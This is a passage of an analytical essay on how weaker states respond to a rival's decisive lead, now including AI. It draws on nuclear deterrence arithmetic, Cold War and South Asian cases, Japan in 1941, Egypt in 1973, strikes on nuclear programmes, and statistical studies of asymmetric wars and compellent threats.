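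Whether a laggard can retaliate depends heavily on how reliable the leader's strike and defence are. Suppose the laggard has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one on the ground. The chance that at least one survives and reaches its target is about 95%. If the leader also has a defence that stops 90% of the survivors, the chance falls to 26%, and a 99% defence cuts it to 3%. Cheap interceptors would therefore make a big difference, as Pimpale says. But if the strike and the defence were each only 90% effective, the chance would be back at 95%. The leader would have to launch without knowing which of these figures was right. One wrong assumption, for instance about decoys, could also spare dozens of missiles at once.

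Fearon's argument therefore seems stronger on what a leader would dare to do. It is weaker if AI advances so fast that the laggard has no time to build decoys or new submarines. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author and a former White House technology official, concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation.

The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Moscow built quieter submarines, gave them longer-range missiles so that they could stay near home, and in the 1980s put intercontinental missiles on trucks. It did this rather than strike before the gap got worse, but it had about two decades, and the lagging state Pimpale describes might have much less.

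### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike in cold blood, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Schelling analysed this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

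Suppose a government would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 95 if it struck first itself, since the enemy would retaliate, and nothing if neither struck. Striking first makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 95%. If striking first would destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the loss to 60, the threshold would fall to 60%. The enemy can make the same calculation. It sees that the first government is now more likely to strike, raises its own estimate of an attack, and moves closer to its own threshold. The first government sees this and raises its estimate in turn, and the cycle continues.

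In a lopsided contest, the leader becomes more willing to strike first because only it can hope to disarm the other side. The laggard gains little from a full-scale attack on a much stronger enemy, but it can make the leader's first strike pointless by ensuring that its own weapons launch before they are destroyed. It might launch as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles, authorise local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or hand part of the launch decision to a machine.

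Each of these measures makes an accident more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Both sides in the Cold War also loosened control over their nuclear weapons. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge recalls in *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, a 2018 essay, that some American commanders had authority to use nuclear weapons, so escalation could have begun without explicit orders from the president. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand", which was meant to give a bunker crew authority to launch if Moscow went silent after an attack.

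Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, but so far there is little sign of it. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is now used in nuclear command mainly for predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

### Threatening to go first: NATO and Pakistan

A state that expects to lose a conventional war can threaten to use nuclear weapons first. NATO did so when it faced larger Soviet armies in Europe. In 1952 its members agreed to raise 96 divisions but found they could not afford them, and in December 1954 they approved plans that relied on early nuclear use. By the early 1970s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, including artillery shells. Under "flexible response", adopted in 1967, NATO would answer an attack with the same level of force if it could and deliberately escalate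 if it was losing.

NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first partly because Soviet conventional forces were larger. But in the 1950s the United States was also far ahead in nuclear weapons, which made the threat less risky, and Washington wanted to save money. Russia's later behavior suggests that conventional weakness did matter. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, when it had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993, after losing that advantage. The comparison is imperfect because Warsaw Pact documents found in East Germany show plans for early nuclear use despite the promise. NATO also kept the option of first use after the Soviet threat had gone.

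The political scientist Vipin Narang named this posture "asymmetric escalation" in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). A state that adopts it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and quickly, against a conventional attack, and deploys weapons and procedures that make the threat believable. Under "assured retaliation", the posture of China and India, a state threatens nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack. Narang found that asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks better than other postures, but also made accidents and unauthorised use more likely.

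Pakistan is a modern example of an outmatched nuclear state. After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India took weeks to mobilise its army, and outside pressure built up before it could act. Indian officers then developed Cold Start, a plan for quick, shallow invasions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, India would trade the captured land for extremists it wanted Pakistan to extradite, and it assumed that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons over a small incursion.

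In April 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant for use against an invading army. Khalid Kidwai, the general who had run Pakistan's nuclear programme, said its purpose was to "pour cold water on Cold Start", India's plan for rapid conventional attack (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Pakistani strategists said they were only copying flexible response, NATO's Cold War strategy.

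The order of events suggests that India's Cold Start plan prompted Pakistan to develop the Nasr missile. But Pakistan had been the weaker side since 1947, and it began its bomb programme in 1972, after India had helped to break off its eastern half as Bangladesh. Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons because it was weaker, and Cold Start explains why it later wanted small ones. Cold Start was itself a response to the militant groups that Pakistan had supported as a cheap way to fight a stronger neighbour.

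Battlefield nuclear weapons are dangerous because troops may have to choose between using them and losing them as the enemy advances. According to a reply from the Pakistani side in South Asian Voices, the National Command Authority keeps central control of the Nasr missile and does not delegate it to army corps. Central control reduces the risk of unauthorised use, but it also makes it less likely that the missile would be ready in time.

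In May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda judge to have nuclear roles. Pakistan had about 170 nuclear warheads and India about 190, but neither used any, and both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, Nasr, did not deter the strikes, but it may have discouraged a ground invasion. India attacked with missiles and drones and kept its tanks at home, though nobody can show that it would otherwise have sent them. Three months later, Pakistan announced a new rocket force armed with conventional missiles. Its leaders seem to have concluded that they needed more options below the nuclear level.

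### Russia's answer to missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. Pimpale argues that arms control has worked only where both sides faced similar costs, and the treaty's end fits that claim. The United States withdrew in June 2002, when Russia was weak. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's reply, including Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with supposedly almost unlimited range; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and destroy a port.

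Progress on Burevestnik has been slow. Putin said in October 2023 that it had passed a test, but many Western experts were sceptical, according to the Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). After several catastrophic failures, Russia tested it in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 kilometres and about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda thought then that it was probably still several years from deployment. In August 2026 two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another launch, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

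Russia also claims to have tested Poseidon in October 2025. The following month it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry the torpedo, which may enter service in late 2026. Russia began deploying Sarmat in November 2026, more than eight years late and after most of its test launches had failed, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026).

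Fearon says only that Russian concerns about American missile defence "appear to have contributed" to all this. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and Russia has about 2,600 warheads for its strategic forces, so the existing defence could not come close to blocking a Russian attack. Moscow must have feared what the system might become, much as a state that is behind in AI might fear a breakthrough that has not happened. President Trump's plan for a much larger shield, Golden Dome, has since made that fear more reasonable.

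Missile defence best explains why Russia wanted weapons that approach by unusual routes. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole modernisation, which had other motives too. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile and would probably exist anyway. Soviet engineers had already considered giant nuclear torpedoes in the 1950s. In *Busting the Burevestnik* (2024), an Arms Control Wonk podcast episode, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth discuss whether bureaucratic politics kept Burevestnik going.

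### China's build-up

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept a small arsenal for more than half a century. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now has about 620 and is building roughly 350 new missile silos. Growth slowed to about 20 warheads in 2025, but the Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon has dropped its forecast of 1,500 by 2035, and even that would be less than half the current American stockpile.

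American superiority alone does not explain the build-up, because the United States had an enormous nuclear lead in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and China barely reacted. By 2020 China was far richer, and American missile defences and precise conventional weapons had made a small nuclear force less safe. Kristensen and colleagues also list improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals, the balance between mobile and fixed missiles, and national prestige among the likely motives. China's case suggests that a laggard reacts when it thinks its deterrent is becoming vulnerable and it can afford to respond, and that a large but stable gap is not enough.

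China may also be preparing to launch faster. The Pentagon estimated that China probably had five early-warning satellites in early 2025, and believes China intends to fire on warning of an attack. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues say this does not prove a formal change of policy. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first and stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles.

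### When conventional war threatens nuclear weapons

A war over Taiwan could strain China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, even if nobody planned a nuclear attack. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that American conventional operations could endanger China's ability to retaliate, and that Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect this was intentional. If China used attack submarines to blockade Taiwan, the United States would hunt them, and might also sink nuclear missile submarines or destroy radio stations that served both types of submarine. Beijing might then see limited nuclear use as its "least-bad response". Chinese officials have privately said that they reserve the right to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces.

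Attacks on command systems can cause similar confusion. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that a state might take an attack on radars or communications used for both conventional and nuclear operations as the start of an attack on its deterrent. He thought cyber operations were especially risky. An AI that was very good at breaking into military networks would make such mistakes more likely, since the victim could not tell whether an intruder wanted to read its messages or block its launch orders.

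Others think Talmadge exaggerates. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel found from Chinese-language sources and interviews that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which should discourage their leaders from even limited nuclear use. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, replied to Talmadge in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that the chances of nuclear use remain "very small".

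Recent wars partly support Blair. Besides India's strikes on Pakistan's bases, Ukraine attacked air bases that housed Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, using drones hidden in cargo trucks. Neither Pakistan nor Russia used nuclear weapons in response. But neither stood to lose its ability to retaliate, because Russia still had its submarines and silos and India stopped after a few days. The greater danger is an attack that puts a state's whole deterrent in doubt, which no nuclear state has yet suffered.

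### Do these responses make war less likely?

The risk of escalation depends on how the outmatched state responds. A larger force that can survive an attack should make the state's leaders calmer. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders who worry less about losing their weapons may be less likely to overreact. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos, so it adds to Russia's power to retaliate without giving Washington much reason to strike first.

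The risk from silos depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. If a missile carries several, an enemy can destroy them all with one or two of its own warheads, so both sides gain by firing early. China does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields. Launch on warning, battlefield nuclear weapons and automation are the most dangerous responses, because they leave less time and fewer people to catch a mistake.

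Even the safer measures may not reassure the leading state. In a paper for Brookings (2019), Talmadge explained that some American strategists want to be able to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, hoping that this would deter China and give Washington more leverage in a crisis. They therefore see harder-to-find Chinese missiles as a threat. A lagging state that restores its deterrent takes away that leverage, and the leading state may respond by building up its forces further.

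AI could also push laggards towards the riskier measures. A state that fears for its missiles can build more, but extra missiles do not help if it fears that an intruder will block the order to fire. The remedy then is to give someone the authority to fire in advance. British prime ministers write letters by hand, kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine, that tell the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Advance authority is fairly safe on a hidden submarine with weeks to decide. It is much less safe with a truck-mounted missile crew that has lost contact with its headquarters and believes it has five minutes left.

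## Case histories: weaker states that attacked, waited or were attacked

According to bargaining theory, a weaker state has reason to attack when it expects to lose a lot of ground quickly, and little reason otherwise. Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union after 1945 are a good test of this, because both were at odds with the United States, which had far more industry, but only Japan attacked. Egypt attacked a stronger neighbour in 1973 because it feared that nothing would change. Iraq and Iran built up nuclear programmes, and stronger enemies bombed them.

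### Japan attacks before the oil runs out

In 1941 American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and many Japanese leaders knew that this made defeat likely. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned in 1940 that Tokyo would burn down three times in a war with the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009) attributes Japan's choice to go to war to pride and the threat of economic ruin.

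Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. On 2 July 1941 its leaders decided to occupy southern French Indochina as a step towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, accepting the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and the British and Dutch supported him. Japan lost about 80% of its oil supply. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, the head of Japan's economic planning board expected the blockade to bring the country down within two years. The navy had enough oil for a year and a half of war.

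Japan's military position was also about to get worse. In 1941 its navy had 70% of the American navy's tonnage, and its planners expected American shipbuilding to cut that to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Because they expected only a small drop in 1942, Japan could have waited another year on the naval figures alone. The oil shortage and the American build-up in the Philippines made the decision urgent. Paul (1995) notes in *Time Pressure and War Initiation* that Japanese commanders thought Allied reinforcements would make an advance southward virtually impossible by March 1942.

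Japan had other options. It could have met American demands by withdrawing from China and Indochina. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, urged the army to give way for a time, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused, and Konoye resigned in October. Army planners also liked the idea of taking Malaya first and leaving the Philippines alone, which was less dangerous because it might have delayed American entry into the war. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines would then sit across its supply line. Its leaders were also sure that Washington would fight if Japan attacked Britain, and Japan dropped the plan because of this untested assumption. Record thinks they did not appreciate how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over European colonies.

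The Japanese leaders who chose war never expected to conquer the United States. They planned to seize South-East Asia and a ring of Pacific islands, inflict heavy losses on the Americans at each island, and negotiate once the United States tired of the war or Germany defeated Britain. Several of the decision-makers were army officers, but the army had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy.

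A temporary deal had little appeal for Japan. In September 1941 its war and navy ministries argued that if Japan made concessions for peace, a better-armed United States would later demand more. This was the commitment problem as Japanese officials saw it, and they had grounds for the worry. In November, Morton records, two senior American officers recommended a temporary settlement partly because it would give them time to finish the defences of the Philippines.

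Japan's attack partly supports the prediction that superiority provokes rivals, but the United States had been far richer than Japan for decades without provoking an attack. In 1940 and 1941, Japan began to expect that it would fall behind much faster, and the embargo that its own conquests had brought on made its outlook much worse. Controls on chip exports resemble that embargo because the leader withholds something that its rival cannot make in sufficient quantity. The resemblance is limited because a country short of chips falls behind in AI, whereas Japan without oil could not have sent its fleet to sea.

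### Egypt fights for a strip of Sinai

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. President Anwar Sadat feared that the stalemate would become permanent, rather than that Israel's power would suddenly grow. In 1971 he offered peace in return for a full withdrawal, but Israel refused to return to the pre-1967 lines. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to support a peaceful settlement in the Middle East, and Sadat suspected that Moscow, which supplied his weapons, was turning away from him. In September 1973 he told his spokesman Mohammed Heikal that this was Egypt's last chance to regain Sinai, since its army was at its peak and would receive no more arms.

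Sadat planned a limited attack on Israel. On 6 October 1973, while Syria attacked in the north, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on a strip roughly ten kilometres deep, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them from the Israeli air force. Within three weeks Israeli troops had crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army. The superpowers also came close to a clash. When Moscow hinted that it might send troops, Washington raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Yet Sadat got most of what he wanted. The war drew the United States into brokering a settlement, and by 1982 Israel had returned nearly all of Sinai under a peace treaty.

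*Asymmetric Conflicts* (Paul, 1994) examines six wars that weaker states started, including Japan's in 1941 and Egypt's in 1973. Paul assumes that the two states have a serious conflict of interests and that the weaker one cares more about the issue, is dissatisfied with its situation, and fears that the situation will get worse or stay the same. Japan feared that its situation would get worse, while Egypt feared that its situation would not change.

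Many states meet all four conditions for decades without attacking. Paul therefore looked for things that change shortly before a war: a plan for a quick war with limited aims, a short-term gain in offensive weapons, the backing of a great power, and a shift in who holds power at home. The plan for a limited war seemed to matter most.

Paul's best evidence comes from wars that the same states had earlier put off. Sadat planned to attack in 1971 but held back, largely because promised Soviet weapons had not arrived. Some Japanese leaders wanted to fight Russia in 1895 and again in 1902, but Japan waited until 1904, when it had modern battleships, new torpedoes and a British alliance. Pakistan held back from attacking in Kashmir in 1962, when President Kennedy opposed it. It attacked in 1965, when it had a brief edge in tanks and jets and feared that India's rearmament would soon erase it.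 In each case, the grievance hardly changed between the delay and the attack, but the attacker had become stronger, at least for a while, or better supported.

So a weak state that starts a war often does so during a brief period of strength, and it has something it can seize and hold. An AI laggard that bombed its rival's laboratories would gain no territory to hold during negotiations. Paul's conditions look more worrying for Taiwan, where China is strong locally, cares a great deal, and could aim for a quick, limited war.

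### The Soviet Union waits out the American monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, the closest any country has come to a decisive technological lead. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief. But in public he belittled the bomb, telling a journalist in 1946 that it was meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

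Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949. That summer the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

In the meantime Stalin relied on his army. It shrank from about 11 million soldiers in 1945 to about 3 million in 1948, but Western planners still believed it could overrun most of Western Europe, which was in effect a hostage against an American nuclear attack.

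In June 1948, as the Western powers moved towards a separate West German state with its own currency, Stalin cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, though these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The quarrel was about Germany and would probably have happened without the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from challenging the West, though it may have made him more careful about how far he went.

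The Soviet Union expected the gap to close, so it could wait. In bargaining theory, the United States had the incentive to attack because its advantage was running out, and some Americans were tempted. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell made his proposal in the same years. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites within a week.

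Truman's government had practical reasons to reject preventive war. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent the Red Army from marching west. NSC 68, the strategy paper of April 1950, added that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. By the time the American arsenal could do far more damage, the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

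The comparison with AI is weakest on whether a laggard can catch up. The Soviet Union could end the American nuclear monopoly by building one bomb, and having the bomb did not greatly speed up American science. If AI systems speed up AI research, a laggard that steals the leader's best model may still fall further behind every month unless it also has enough computing power. Its position would then be more like Japan's in 1941 than the Soviet Union's in 1945.

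### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme is a natural comparison for an AI project because it offers the prospect of a jump in power that rivals can often see coming. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. His count predates the recent strikes on Iran.

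Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a plan as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised force, argued for it in private or asked another country to help. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had already been in violent conflict, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and the prospect of international condemnation apparently did not either.

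FORRT, an open-science project, lists a rerun of the 2010 study in its entry *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. The rerun used the original data and code and produced the same estimate for earlier violent conflict. The calculation is therefore sound, but it rests on few attacks. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two in peacetime, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and only the first falls within the 2010 study, which stops in 2000. The study's results therefore come mostly from attacks during wars and from attacks that never happened.

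The finding about costs also fits poorly with individual cases. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military costs were too high. India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. Perhaps costs matter mainly once a government is already considering an attack. If so, counting planned attacks together with actual ones could hide the effect of costs.

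The American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of restraint. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs it from declassified papers. According to the National Security Archive's summary (2001), President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan. The options included tactical nuclear weapons. In a State Department study, officials thought that a Chinese bomb would not change the basic imbalance between the two countries, and that Washington would go on facing border wars and Chinese-backed revolutions. They advised no change of policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).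 China tested its bomb in October 1964 without American interference, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. It moved its nuclear work to secret sites and put far more effort into getting a bomb, which it was close to having when the 1991 Gulf War began. American bombers then missed some of the plants because Washington did not know they existed. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, nonetheless thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Nobody knows whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, because that depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor.

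In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought directly and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. The first reason no longer held after 2024, when the two countries fired missiles at each other's territory. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States then dropped bunker-busting bombs on the buried plant at Fordow. This sequence fits their theory well, although other changes, such as the weakening of Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria, might also have made an attack more likely.

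Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade without building a weapon, which gave it bargaining power and shortened the route to a bomb. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building one, and Iran was in talks with the United States when Israel struck. So the policy of stopping just short of a weapon provoked an attack without providing the protection a finished weapon might have given.

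The bombing did heavy damage, but American officials disagreed about whether it had set Iran back by months or by up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, with wider aims, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at targets across the region, including data centres, and by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a risk Fuhrmann had named years earlier.

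The main attacks, with the attacker's strength relative to its target, were these:

| Attack | Attacker's position | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | At war, gaining the upper hand | Delayed production; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | At war, roughly equal | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Stronger | Destroyed the reactor; Iraq continued in secret |
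| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | At war, roughly equal | Damaged an unfinished plant |
| United States on Iraq, 1991 | At war, far stronger | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
| Iraq on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | At war, weaker | Missed |
| United States on Iraq, 1993 | Far stronger | Set back one method of enrichment |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Stronger | Destroyed the reactor; no known attempt to rebuild |
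| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Far stronger | Heavy damage; uranium stock unaccounted for |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Far stronger | Killed the supreme leader; started a regional war |

In peacetime the attacker was always the stronger side. Weaker states sometimes wanted to attack but did not go ahead. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967, Pakistan considered hitting Indian installations in 1984, and Libya looked for partners against Dimona after the Osirak raid. Fuhrmann notes that weak states often cannot destroy an enemy's programme without help from allies. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of computer sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges and was also widely attributed to the stronger side. An AI laggard that bombed the leader's data centres in peacetime would have no precedent in the nuclear age.

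The attacks worked best against a young programme with one vital site and a foreign supplier that could be scared off, as in Syria. The leading AI companies have many sites, and their expertise is domestic.

### What the cases cannot settle

Wars that did not happen are hard to count. Suppose that weaker states under time pressure went to war six times and held back sixty times. Someone who studied only the six wars would find time pressure in all of them and might conclude that it leads to war, although it did so in only one case in eleven. Paul saw this problem and also rated cases in which leaders considered war and decided against it. But he scored each factor from 0 to 10 himself, already knowing how each case had ended, which makes it easy to see more pressure in the crises that led to war.

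Fuhrmann and Kreps also included attacks that governments considered but did not carry out, so their data depended on what those governments disclosed. American archives from the 1960s are largely open, while Chinese and Soviet ones are much less so. The missing cases could include some in which superiority discouraged a challenge.

Writers on AI also choose examples to fit what they already expect, such as Japan if they think a lopsided lead provokes war, or the Soviet Union if they think rivals adapt. Only the American nuclear monopoly comes close to a decisive technological lead, and one case is not enough to tell why the weaker side waited. Stalin may have waited because he expected to have a bomb soon, because the war had killed some 27 million of his people, or because he was cautious by temperament. The most relevant case for AI would be a Soviet Union whose bomb programme was failing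 while the American lead kept growing, but this never happened.

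## Statistical studies of lopsided wars, threats and terrorism

Political scientists have studied how often an outmatched side resists, gives in or lashes out by compiling and comparing every war, threat or rebel group that fits a fixed definition. No such dataset covers leads in AI, which are too new. Existing datasets measure strength by soldiers, population, military spending or nuclear weapons, so they are useful for understanding AI only if rivals respond to an AI lead much as they responded to those older kinds of superiority.

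### Weak sides that refuse a fair fight

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces and counted a war as lopsided if one product was at least ten times the other. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and it did better as time went on. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a reading note on his later book of the same title, gives the results by half-century:

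| Period | Lopsided wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 35% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51% |

The article's own count is a little generous to the weak, because Arreguín-Toft treats stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes of lopsided wars by how the two sides fought. A side that takes the direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by beating its army. A side that takes the indirect approach attacks the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do this by harassing soldiers and avoiding battles, and strong states do it by bombing cities or brutalising civilians. If both sides take the same approach, the stronger side keeps its advantage, and it won 76% of such wars. If the approaches differ, the weaker side can drag the war out until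 the stronger one tires of it. The weaker side won 63% of these wars, which lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years when both sides took the same approach.

On this account, the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's model for what a technological lead can do, is a poor guide. Iraq met the American-led coalition with tanks in open desert, which is how weak sides usually lose, and later opponents could learn from that mistake.

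Arreguín-Toft's numbers imply that the 63% figure rests on only about 22 of some 170 wars, those in which the two sides took different approaches, and that the weaker side won about 14 of them. If three of those wins were judged losses instead, its share would fall to half. Some classifications were also judgement calls. For example, he counted Vietnam as a war of differing approaches, although the two sides' approaches were similar in parts of it.

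His explanation also accounts for little of the rise in the weaker side's share of victories. Wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 6% of the total in the early nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. If the weaker side's victory rate had stayed fixed for each type of war, that change would have lifted its overall share of victories only from 26% to 33%. The actual rise was much larger, so most of it must have come from something else, such as nationalism or foreign help.

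These wars provide little evidence on whether superiority provokes attack, because only eleven of them are also on Paul's list of wars that weaker sides started. In the rest, Arreguín-Toft treats the stronger side as the attacker, so the weaker side was choosing how to resist an invasion that had already begun.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) examines the stronger side's technology, using data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and a guerrilla campaign. Great powers defeated insurgents in 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% afterwards. For other states the figure fell from 80% to 33%.

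They argue that better equipment cut armies off from the people around them. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought or seized their food locally, and in doing so learned the local languages and quarrels and who was helping the rebels. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from home and needs more of its men to run its machines, so it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders and makes new enemies when it punishes the wrong people.

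Lyall and Wilson calculated how many soldiers each government had per armoured vehicle in 167 insurgencies since 1918. With other factors held constant, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies halved a government's estimated chance of winning, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 89%. Foreign aid and a safe refuge for the rebels cut the chance by 87%, and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59%. A government's share of world military and economic power made no detectable difference in this period. Some of the reported ranges exceed a 100% reduction, which is impossible for a probability, so the estimates show the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

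Later work casts some doubt on the mechanism. If mechanised armies often punished the wrong people, they should kill more civilians, but Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no link between mechanisation and civilian deaths in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* links American armoured units with fewer civilian casualties than troops on foot or in lighter vehicles, perhaps because crews behind armour have more time to decide whether to shoot. Neither work tested who won.

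If armies lost to guerrillas because they lacked information, AI might help where tanks made things worse, because software can search phone records and drone video for guerrillas whom soldiers cannot identify by sight. But a country leading in AI could repeat the mistake that Lyall and Wilson describe if it used the technology mainly to replace soldiers.

### When strong states make demands

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept terms once an American victory in AI is clearly coming. The record of past demands is discouraging. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41%. Stronger states did worse than weaker ones:

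| Who made the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A state that outspent its target on arms | 163 | 36% |
| A state that did not | 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear state, against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
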